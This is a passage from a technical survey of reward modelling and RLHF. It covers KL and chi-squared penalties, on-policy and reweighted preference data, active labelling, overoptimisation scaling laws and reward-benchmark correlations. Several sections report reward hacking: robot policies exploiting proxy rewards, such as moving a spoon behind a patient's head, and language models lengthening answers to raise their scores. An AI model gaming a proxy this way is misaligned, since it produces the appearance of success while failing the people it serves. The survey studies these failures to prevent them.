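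One can use the bound by maximising the learned reward minus a penalty, which is the square root of the chi-squared divergence multiplied by a weight of $\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-q^2}$. In the example, the weight is 0.011, and the penalised score is 0.989 for always giving the good response and 0.001 for always giving the bad one. But computing the weight requires the learned reward's correlation with the true reward, which nobody can observe.

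The guarantee is also weaker than low regret. It ensures that the policy does no worse than the base policy, but ensures a near-optimal policy only if the base policy is already near-optimal. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, yet the lower bound is never positive, so an optimiser that strictly followed the bound would keep the base policy.

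In tasks with many steps, they apply the divergence to the policy's occupancy measure, which is the (discounted) share of time it spends in each state and action. A penalty on the action probabilities alone can miss large changes in the states the policy reaches. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy. Its action probabilities stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. For a one-step chat response, the two penalties are the same.

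Their experiments covered five tasks, each with a proxy that fails when optimised without a penalty. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
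| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Any penalty prevented the collapse. In the glucose task, the gain came almost entirely from measuring occupancy instead of actions. Replacing KL with chi-squared usually helped less than that change, and KL did slightly better in a variant of the pandemic task that measured only the states visited. For the language model, with a larger reward model as the true reward, chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of weights, as in the three-response example. This may matter more than the best scores, because they chose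 the weights for those scores by looking at the true reward, which a developer cannot do.

### Stopping early

One can also limit how far a policy moves by stopping optimisation before it converges. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a rule for when to stop. The rule assumes a known limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, treated as directions in the space of policies described earlier. At first, the policy moves roughly in the proxy's direction, but it has to turn when it reaches a boundary of what is possible. As long as its direction of movement stays within $90^\circ-\theta$ of the proxy's direction, the return increases under every reward that the assumption allows. The rule stops optimisation just before the return under any of these rewards would fall.

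If the optimisation process is concave, this stopping point is the best possible in the worst case. In other cases, stopping there may give up some true reward, because going slightly further would lower the return under only one of the candidate rewards and still raise it under most of them. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, across a wide range of environments and rewards, optimising a proxy often raises the true reward and then lowers it, which makes stopping early worthwhile.

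The rule depends on a global property of the reward that the data may not reveal. In the three-response example, the angle between the faulty and the true reward is about 99 degrees. Any correct limit $\theta$ would be above 90 degrees, so the rule would forbid any optimisation, even though optimising with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$ nearly reaches the best policy. Someone who estimated the angle from the correlation on the data, which is 0.999, would get about 2.5 degrees.

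### Clipping the KL penalty

In practice, the penalty is often weaker than the formulas suggest. Training software estimates the KL divergence from sampled log ratios, $\ell=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and often clips each one to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, because a few extreme values can destabilise training. Tang and colleagues work out what this costs. For a fixed policy, they compare the objective that a developer measures, using the learned reward and $K$ responses to each of $n$ prompts, with the KL-penalised true reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the two differ by at most

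$$(1+2\beta\tau)\,\alpha\;+\;\mathcal{C}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\;+\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max(|\ell|-\tau,\,0)\big], \qquad \alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}.$$

The term with $\alpha$ is sampling error, which shrinks as the developer tests more prompts and responses. The middle term is the reward model's error under distribution shift, where $\mathcal C$ is the averaged coefficient described earlier, with separate factors for prompts and policies. The last term is the penalty that clipping removes, and it remains however large the sample is.

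A lower threshold reduces sampling error but removes more of the penalty. Tang and colleagues show that the bound is smallest when the developer clips the most extreme fraction $2\alpha$ of the log ratios, which is 4.4% with 10,000 prompts, four responses to each and $\delta=0.05$.

This rule balances errors in measuring a fixed policy, but it can be dangerous when used for training. At $\beta=0.1$ in the three-response example, the optimised policy gives the good response 99.3% of the time, so the rule sets the threshold at that response's log ratio, about 0.69. The penalty for always giving the bad response then drops from 0.92 to 0.07. The optimal policy under this clipped objective gives the bad response about 75% of the time, compared with 0.05% under the full penalty. Clipping reduces the penalty most for the responses with the largest density ratios, where the data provide the least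 evidence about the reward model's accuracy.

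## The view that data should be renewed as the policy changes

A penalty that keeps the policy near the data also keeps it away from good responses that are not in the data. The alternative is to update the data as the policy changes, either by collecting comparisons of its new responses or by giving more weight to old comparisons of similar responses. The data distribution then has to suit only the next policy, rather than every policy that optimisation might produce.

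Suppose that, in the three-response example, the policy can raise a response's probability at most tenfold between rounds of labelling. The bad response, which the reward model overrates, can then rise from 0.01% to 0.1%, then 1%, then 10%. When it reaches 10%, about 180 of every 1,000 comparisons of the policy's responses set the bad response against a better one, and people reject it in most of them. Getting as many such pairs from the original distribution would take about 900,000 comparisons. The labelling has to happen before the policy gives the bad response every time, because labellers would then be comparing identical responses and their choices would contain no information.

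Renewing the data corrects a reward model's overestimates more reliably than its underestimates. The policy tends to produce responses that the reward model overrates, so people soon judge them. The policy rarely produces an excellent response that the reward model underrates, so that mistake can persist. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly notes that online preference optimisation is limited by what the model being trained produces.

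*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop that addresses both kinds of error. In each round, the current policy answers a new prompt twice, someone picks the better answer, and the algorithm adds the pair to the dataset and refits the reward model and the policy. The reward fit also favours reward functions under which some policy would do very well. This optimism, the reverse of pessimism, makes sense when new labels can correct reward estimates that are too high, but is dangerous otherwise.

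### How each round improves the next

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why renewal can work even without optimism. They study policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)},$$

where $\phi$ lists known features and $\theta$ has length at most $R$. The target is the best policy under the KL-penalised true reward, with weights $\theta^*$, and the error is the distance from the learned weights to $\theta^*$. Their coverage measure $C(r)$ considers sampling policies within distance $r$ of the target. It is the largest factor by which the target's feature variance can exceed such a policy's, in any direction. It equals 1 at $r=0$ and never exceeds $e^{2r}$.

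Their lower bound applies to any method that sees only $n$ comparisons of the reference policy's responses. In the hardest tasks, the target policy gives many responses about equally often, but the reference policy very rarely gives some of them. Ignoring factors that depend on the number of responses, the worst-case error is at least on the order of $\sqrt{C(R)/n}$, so reducing the error to $\varepsilon$ takes about $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons.

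This limit applies to sampling from the reference policy, not to fixed data in general. In those tasks, sampling all the responses equally often could avoid the factor $C(R)$. That works for a short list of responses but not for all possible texts.

On-policy DPO draws $n$ new pairs from the current policy in each round and fits DPO to that batch, with the original reference policy in the formula. If the current error is at most $r_k$, then with high probability the next one is at most $r_{k+1}$, where

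$$r_{k+1}^2 = A\,C(r_k)$$

and $A$ shrinks like $1/n$, apart from a logarithm. A smaller error gives better coverage, which gives a smaller error in the next round.

For example, with $C(r)=e^{2r}$, $R=3$ and $A=0.0056$, the bound on the error falls from 3 to 1.50, 0.34, 0.10 and 0.08 over four rounds. If all four batches came from the reference policy, the bound would be 0.75, and it would take about 330 batches to reach 0.08.

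Each batch generally needs at least on the order of $C(R)$ comparisons. After $K$ rounds, the squared error is at most the larger of two terms. One is of order $R^2/n$, up to logarithmic factors, and the other is $R^2\eta^{2K}$ for some $\eta$ below 1, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The total number of comparisons required is roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$. Renewal therefore removes the factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ that multiplies $C(R)$, but not $C(R)$ itself, because the first batch still comes from the reference policy. If that policy almost never gives a good response, the process may never start.

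The theorem needs several assumptions:

- People choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. If another AI model supplies the labels instead, the policy converges to that model's preferences.
- The target policy belongs to the family, so the features are the right ones. Otherwise an extra error remains.
- The target policy's responses vary in every feature direction.
- Coverage worsens in a regular way with distance from the target. This is a mild condition, since one can always use the bound $e^{2r}$ in place of $C(r)$.
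- The KL weight $\beta$ is about $1/R$, which amounts to bounded true rewards. Without this, the number of comparisons grows by a further factor that is exponential in $\beta R$.

### Fresh responses and stale labels

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a larger reward model instead of humans to label the data. It improved steadily over five rounds, whereas ordinary DPO, trained for five passes over the first round's pairs, stopped improving early and then got worse. However, the on-policy runs used five times as many labels, so the difference could be due to fresher data, more data, or both. In a second test, with a Llama 3 chat model, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0% to 45.4%, while three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%.

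In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the comparison at equal numbers of labels. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices simulated by a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their offline method drew every pair from the starting policy. A periodic method retrained from scratch after every 400 batches of 64 choices, and an online method updated both the reward model and the policy after every batch. The periodic and online methods both did much better than the offline method. A fourth method, which also chose which pairs to label, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline method's result with 200,000.

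The paper also projects a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but that figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the data. Earlier online algorithms collapsed after a certain number of batches despite using fresh data, and the team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

Some of the benefit of iteration doesn't require new human labels. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) notes that iterative DPO has beaten offline DPO even when only a fixed dataset was available. The paper attributes part of the advantage to a separate preference model, which fits people's choices better than DPO's implicit reward.

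But a fixed labelling model can also go out of date. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a weak language model labelled the responses. As the policy changed, its responses became less like the labelling model's training data, and online training did worse than offline training. Fresh responses therefore help only if their labels are still accurate.

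Accurate labels usually require paying people, and training has to wait for the labels in every round. This is not always worthwhile. In Ziegler's style tasks, labels gathered throughout training gave no clear improvement over labels gathered at the start. Kim and colleagues' theory suggests that, if coverage worsens quickly enough with distance, a limited budget can be spent on smaller batches after the first round, as long as the last batch is large enough for the desired precision.

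### Reweighting the comparisons one already has

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* avoids new labels. Let $L_i(r)$ be the expected log loss of reward model $r$ on pairs of responses from policy $\pi_i$. Training on comparisons from the starting policy $\pi_1$ leads to the model with the lowest $L_1$, but optimising the current policy $\pi_i$ requires the one with the lowest $L_i$. If the reward model is misspecified, the two models can differ however large the dataset is.

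Importance weighting makes the old comparisons estimate $L_i$ instead of $L_1$. It multiplies the loss on each comparison by

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The probabilities of the prompt and of the human choice are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The ratios for the two responses multiply, so a pair gets a weight of 100 if each response has become ten times as likely.

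The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Fit a reward model to the labelled pairs from $\pi_1$.
2. Optimise the policy with PPO, penalising its KL divergence from the policy at the start of the round.
3. Compute how likely the new policy is to give each response in the old dataset, and from this the weights.
4. Refit the reward model with these weights, reset PPO's value network and optimiser, and return to step 2.

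Ideally, the refit would follow every policy update, but that would take too much computation. In the language model experiments, the refit happens after every 100,000 training samples.

### One weighted refit, worked through

Suppose a reward model can score responses only by length. It assigns 0 to a short response, $\theta$ to a medium one and $2\theta$ to a long one. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so no value of $\theta$ is right. The starting policy produces short, medium and long responses 45%, 45% and 10% of the time. After some optimisation, the current policy produces them 10%, 45% and 45% of the time.

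| Pair | Share of the data | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | 40.5% | 0.22 | 9% |
| Short and long | 9% | 1 | 9% |
| Medium and long | 9% | 4.5 | 40.5% |

The other 41.5% of pairs have responses of equal length and give no information about $\theta$. With unlimited data, the unweighted fit is $\theta = 0.35$, because most of the informative pairs compare a short response with a medium one, and people usually prefer the medium response. The weighted fit is $\theta = -0.35$, because pairs comparing a medium response with a long one now count most.

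When the policy is optimised again, with a KL penalty towards the current policy and $\beta=0.35$, the unweighted model shifts probability towards long responses, and the average true reward falls from 0.45 to 0.26. The weighted model shifts probability towards shorter responses, and the average rises to 0.51. At $\beta=0.1$, however, the weighted model would lower the average to 0.12, because it now overrates short responses. The correction works only near the current policy, which is why the algorithm moves the KL penalty's reference point there.

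The weights also raise the variance. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. About 585 of 1,000 comparisons are informative, but their effective sample size is only 177.

If the starting policy gave long responses only 1% of the time and split the rest evenly, the effective sample size would be about 20. About ten comparisons of medium with long responses, each with a weight of 41, would make up 69% of the informative weight. There is about a 10% chance that people prefer the long response in at least five of those ten. In that case, $\theta$ would be positive again if the other pairs came out as expected.

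*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* proves that the gap between the refitted model's loss and the best possible loss is at most proportional to $W/\sqrt n$, where $W$ is the largest weight and $n$ is the number of comparisons. If $W$ doubles, the same guarantee therefore requires four times as many comparisons.

Weighting cannot help where the data has no coverage. In the three-response example with $\beta=0.01$, the optimised policy gives the bad response 81.5% of the time, and a comparison of the good response with the bad one gets a weight of about 3,000. But a dataset of 1,000 comparisons has an 82% chance of never including the bad response, in which case no choice of weights can reveal that it is bad.

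### How much the weights contribute

In the language model experiments, a separate gold reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results. The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference responses. Only the first row averages several runs.

| Model and task | Standard method | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
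| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The standard method was PPO, except for the largest model, which used GRPO. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and the judgments instead, three rounds raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra computation was modest, with training time for the smallest model rising from 549 to 653 minutes.

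These are large improvements, but importance weighting probably explains little of them. To control the variance, the researchers flattened the weights to

$$\left(\frac{P_i}{0.9\,P_1+0.1\,P_i}\right)^{0.001},$$

where $P_i$ and $P_1$ are a pair's probabilities under the current and starting policies. The fraction can never exceed 10, so no weight can exceed 1.0023. Even a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely keeps a weight of about 0.9.

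A test on a single run supports the same conclusion. PPO alone had a win rate of 59.6%, and moving the reference point of the KL penalty without refitting the reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full two-round method reached 68.6%.

The clearest evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem in which the researchers did not flatten them. The policy chose points on a plane, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. Ordinary PPO stalled, while three rounds of reweighting produced a policy close to the best one.

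The method also needs the starting policy's probability for every response, which may be unavailable if the data come from several systems. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead tracks the policy by giving the reward model access to the policy's hidden states (its internal activations) as they change.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Someone who does pay for new labels can try to choose the most informative pairs. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the two responses whose feature difference is least covered by past comparisons, which means maximising

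$$\big\|\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the matrix from their pessimistic algorithm. In their four-action problem, all but one of the comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_2$. After 100 comparisons, with $\lambda$ close to zero, another comparison of those two scores about 1, while comparing $a_1$ with $a_3$ scores about 10. The rule therefore recommends testing the feature that the data neglect.

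The rule does not account for how little information a comparison carries when one response is clearly better, which may often be the case when the responses have very different features. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that classical design criteria of this general kind do not suit preference learning. Their own selection methods needed fewer labels in tests on real and synthetic data.

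It also does not account for whether the uncertainty matters. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the main difficulty as finding the uncertainties most relevant to improving the policy. A more exact estimate of how bad a terrible response is, for example, would do little to improve the policy.

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much relevance matters in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They start with recorded trajectories without rewards and collect comparisons one pair at a time. Uniform sampling picks recorded pairs at random. Uncertainty sampling picks the recorded pair on which plausible reward models disagree most about what people would choose. Their own method, Sim-OPRL, learns a model of the environment from the recordings, simulates policies that could still be the best,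 and picks pairs of simulated trajectories on which the reward models disagree.

In theory, uncertainty sampling multiplies the reward part of the regret bound by a factor of at most 1, so it may be no better than uniform sampling. Sim-OPRL removes the reward's concentrability coefficient from the bound, though the recordings must still cover the best policy well enough to predict its effects. In a grid world, uniform sampling needed 105 labels to get within 20 points of the best return on a 100-point scale, while uncertainty sampling needed 66 and Sim-OPRL needed 49.

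Results for language models conflict. Asghari and colleagues' best method generates 16 responses to each prompt and collects a preference between the two on which 100 small reward networks disagree most. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that active selection gave online DPO almost no advantage over random selection and made each cycle take about 20 times as long. They suggest that the current policy's responses are already informative enough.

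The two methods also select data differently. Oh and colleagues choose prompts that draw varied responses from the policy, and then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in implicit reward. A large gap may mean the model is already confident about which response is better, whereas disagreement among reward networks is a more direct sign that a label is needed. Oh and colleagues tested only this selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. It helped in one fragile case, where some runs with random pairs lost much of the model's general ability.

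Kim and colleagues propose a mixture of fixed and renewed data. Half of the pairs come from the current policy, and half come from a distribution computed before training to limit the worst-case uncertainty about any response. With this mixture, two rounds are enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on the reference policy's coverage. Computing the distribution requires solving a separate problem for every prompt, which would be hard at the scale of a language model.

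### Behaviour that must happen before anyone can label it

With on-policy data, people see a mistake only after the policy has made it. This is usually tolerable for a chatbot, because labellers can read a bad response before any user does. But if a policy treats patients, a dangerous treatment could harm someone before an expert can reject it.

Simulation avoids much of this risk. In Pace and colleagues' method, experts judge simulated trajectories, so nobody has to carry out the treatments. The environment model may be wrong about treatments missing from the records, so the method penalises uncertainty about their effects when it chooses which trajectories to show and when it chooses the final policy. It therefore tends to avoid unfamiliar treatments, including any that would have worked well.

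In a simulation of patients with sepsis, Sim-OPRL needed 225 labels to reach the same 20-point target, compared with 642 for uncertainty sampling from the records. A method that could try its policies in the true environment needed 75.

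## Whether low test error predicts a good policy in experiments

The coverage theorems show that low error on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee a good policy in the worst case, but they don't establish how often real reward models come close to that case. This matters because relying on held-out error would avoid the cost and delay of collecting fresh comparisons.

Experiments bear on two disputed points: whether a reward model's fit to held-out comparisons predicts the quality of the optimised policy, and whether trained networks resemble the faulty models whose existence makes a data distribution unsafe by definition, or such models are mainly theoretical.

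### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take far more labels than most teams can afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. Gao et al. held back 10% of the pairs for testing, trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

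The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly it erodes. For best-of-$n$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25 nats and returns to zero at 25 nats. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak score and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$.

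The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

Gao and colleagues also expected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They found weak evidence for this at $n = 1{,}000$. The conditions favoured held-out loss as a predictor, because all the proxies shared an architecture and a labeller, and the labelled responses came from the policy.

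On the second point, independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not explain why the gold score falls. Optimisation would select partly for quality and partly for noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would not fall. If quality and noise had equal variances, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to responses outside the training distribution, such as answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

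A KL penalty did not help in these experiments. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it acted only as early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Dropping the separate reward model does not help either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO-type methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score.

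Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but they could not find a clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

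$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

over the starting policy. The budget $K$ should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992. Growth proportional to $M$ fitted much worse, at 0.571, but $\log M$ reached 0.990, so this proxy's results hardly distinguish the two logarithmic laws. Tests on the larger noise-free proxies favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. The peaks are best cases, because they located each one using the gold score.

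### High test accuracy and bad policies

In robotics, reward models have done very well on held-out comparisons and still produced useless policies. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a robot arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch. They generated trajectories of varying quality by adding different amounts of random action to an expert policy. They then trained reward networks on 52,326 pairs labelled using the true reward, and tested them on 1,770 new pairs.

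| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward | Learned return of the first policy | Learned return of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the bad policy scored higher on the learned reward than the good policy in each task, so poor optimisation does not explain the bad policies.

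The feeding robot shows how this happens. In most of the training trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. The two are nearly equivalent in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, meaning that the network relies on a feature that is correlated with reward in the data but does not cause it. In the reaching task, high joint speed was slightly correlated with reward, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

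Higher validation accuracy did not reliably lead to better policies. When the simulated labellers made random errors, some networks with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than networks trained on less data with 98.5%. EPIC, one of the policy-relevant distances, ranked the networks trained on noisy and clean labels in opposite orders depending on where the team measured it. On the reward model's training data, the noisy-label networks were closer to the true reward, but on the states that the optimised policies visited, they were further from it.

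Tien and colleagues also used a second network to estimate how far the policies had moved from the training data, and penalised them for that distance. The policies got even worse, because they could exploit the penalty network too.

These robots learned from scratch for a million steps, with no penalty except in that test. Nothing kept them near the data, whereas a language model starts near its data and usually moves a limited distance from it.

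Gathering new comparisons during training removes some of these failures but can hide others. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model and an agent together, regularly collecting new comparisons of the agent's behaviour. They then froze the reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they trained the first agent for either 1 million or 8 million steps, with 2,000 comparisons in both cases. The longer training improved the first agent but made the new agents worse.

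The likely reason is the data distribution. An agent with more training soon runs well, so most of its comparisons are between good runs. Few of them show how to get from flailing to running, which an untrained agent needs to learn. The resulting reward model may work for the next policy but be of little use to any other.

A second experiment shows that the outcome can depend heavily on chance. The agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms, and the comparisons included little data from the other room. When McKinney and colleagues used single reward networks, some new agents did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to zero reward. The networks that led to these failures gave high scores to places in the other room that the data hardly covered. Averaging five networks removed the failures, because the networks' accidental high scores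 rarely coincided. The failure that came with more practice in HalfCheetah did not appear in a smaller, simpler grid.

This can also happen when the labels aren't comparisons. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a network trained directly on the true reward in a small grid world. The network closely matched the true reward on transitions from the training environment, but it had learned a different rule. In a changed environment, its rewards would have sent an agent to an object that destroys the goal.

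### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Test accuracy can also mislead because training can be extremely slow even when the reward model ranks every response correctly, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. The speed depends on the reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores of the policy's likely responses are. If these scores are almost equal, the policy gets almost no signal about how to improve. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power $-1/3$.

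In the three-response example, a reward model that scores the good, fair and bad responses 1, 0.99 and 0, instead of their true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, has perfect accuracy. But it gives the two common responses nearly the same score, so the variance of its scores is about 500 times lower than that of the true reward, and the lower bound on training time is about 8 times higher.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. Some of the compared responses came from the starting policy and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from other models. They used a larger reward model as a substitute for the true reward. They also built a sixth reward model by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order.

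| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass of reinforcement learning with each reward model, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy.

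The negative correlations do not mean that accuracy is harmful. The experiment has only six reward models, and the artificial one has both perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. The five trained models have the same ranking by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so this experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Their ranking by accuracy on UltraFeedback is roughly the reverse. For someone choosing among realistic reward models, the more useful lesson may be to test them on the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues report that models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses were poor for training the policy and tended to cause overoptimisation.

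Slow learning is also a different problem from high regret after full optimisation. In the first passes, policies trained on some of the learned reward models gained true reward faster than policies trained on the true reward. With longer training they lost this lead because their true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

### Benchmark scores and downstream results

Developers seldom train a policy on every candidate reward model. Instead, they choose one using a benchmark, usually a fixed set of prompts with better and worse responses. The evidence on whether this works was already mixed in 2024. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark gave larger best-of-N improvements in code and mathematics. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the widely used RewardBench correlated with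 worse policies after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts are new questions from real users, so that the benchmark does not overlap with the tests later used on the policy. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the right answer out of four. Existing models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. Scores correlated strongly with best-of-N results but were only a "helpful signal" for PPO. A policy could do much worse when its reward model came from a different family of language models than its own, even if that reward model had the top score. This fits a theorem by Razin and colleagues that different starting policies can need different reward models.

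Later studies report a wide range of correlations. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and compared the results with two benchmarks, its own (CARE) and a general multilingual one. *ToolRM* (2025) tested 11 reward models on choosing correct calls to software tools. *PRMB* (2026) did the same for counselling conversations, measuring success by how closely the chosen response resembled a counsellor's.

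| Study | Benchmark | Use of the reward model | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | UltraFeedback accuracy | Reinforcement learning | −0.51 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness* | M-RewardBench | Reinforcement learning | $r^2$ below 0.1 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness* | CARE | Reinforcement learning | Positive, $r^2$ above 0.6 |
| *ToolRM* | FC-RewardBench | Best-of-32 | 0.84 on average |
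| *PRMB* | PRMB | Best-of-N | 0.70 (ranks) |
| *PRMB* | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | 0.63 (ranks) |

Correlations tend to be higher for best-of-N because it only chooses among the starting policy's responses. Best-of-32 has a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats, whereas the summarisers trained with DPO and HyPO had moved between 27 and 69 nats. Low reward variance also does no harm, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

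The match between benchmark and task seems to matter at least as much. CARE and M-RewardBench were compared using the same 17 reward models and the same training method, and only the benchmark built around cultural knowledge predicted the results. I would expect this if prompt shift makes general accuracy a poor guide.

These figures need some caution because every high correlation in the table comes from the paper that introduced the benchmark. The reported p-values correspond to only nine reward models, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.63 is negligible. Even a high correlation shows only that the benchmark ranks reward models well, and all of them could still lead to high regret.

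*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench scores tracked reward model quality overall, but a higher score did not always lead to a better chatbot. Policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised their scores by writing longer answers, a failure that a benchmark score would not reveal. Answer lengths stayed stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

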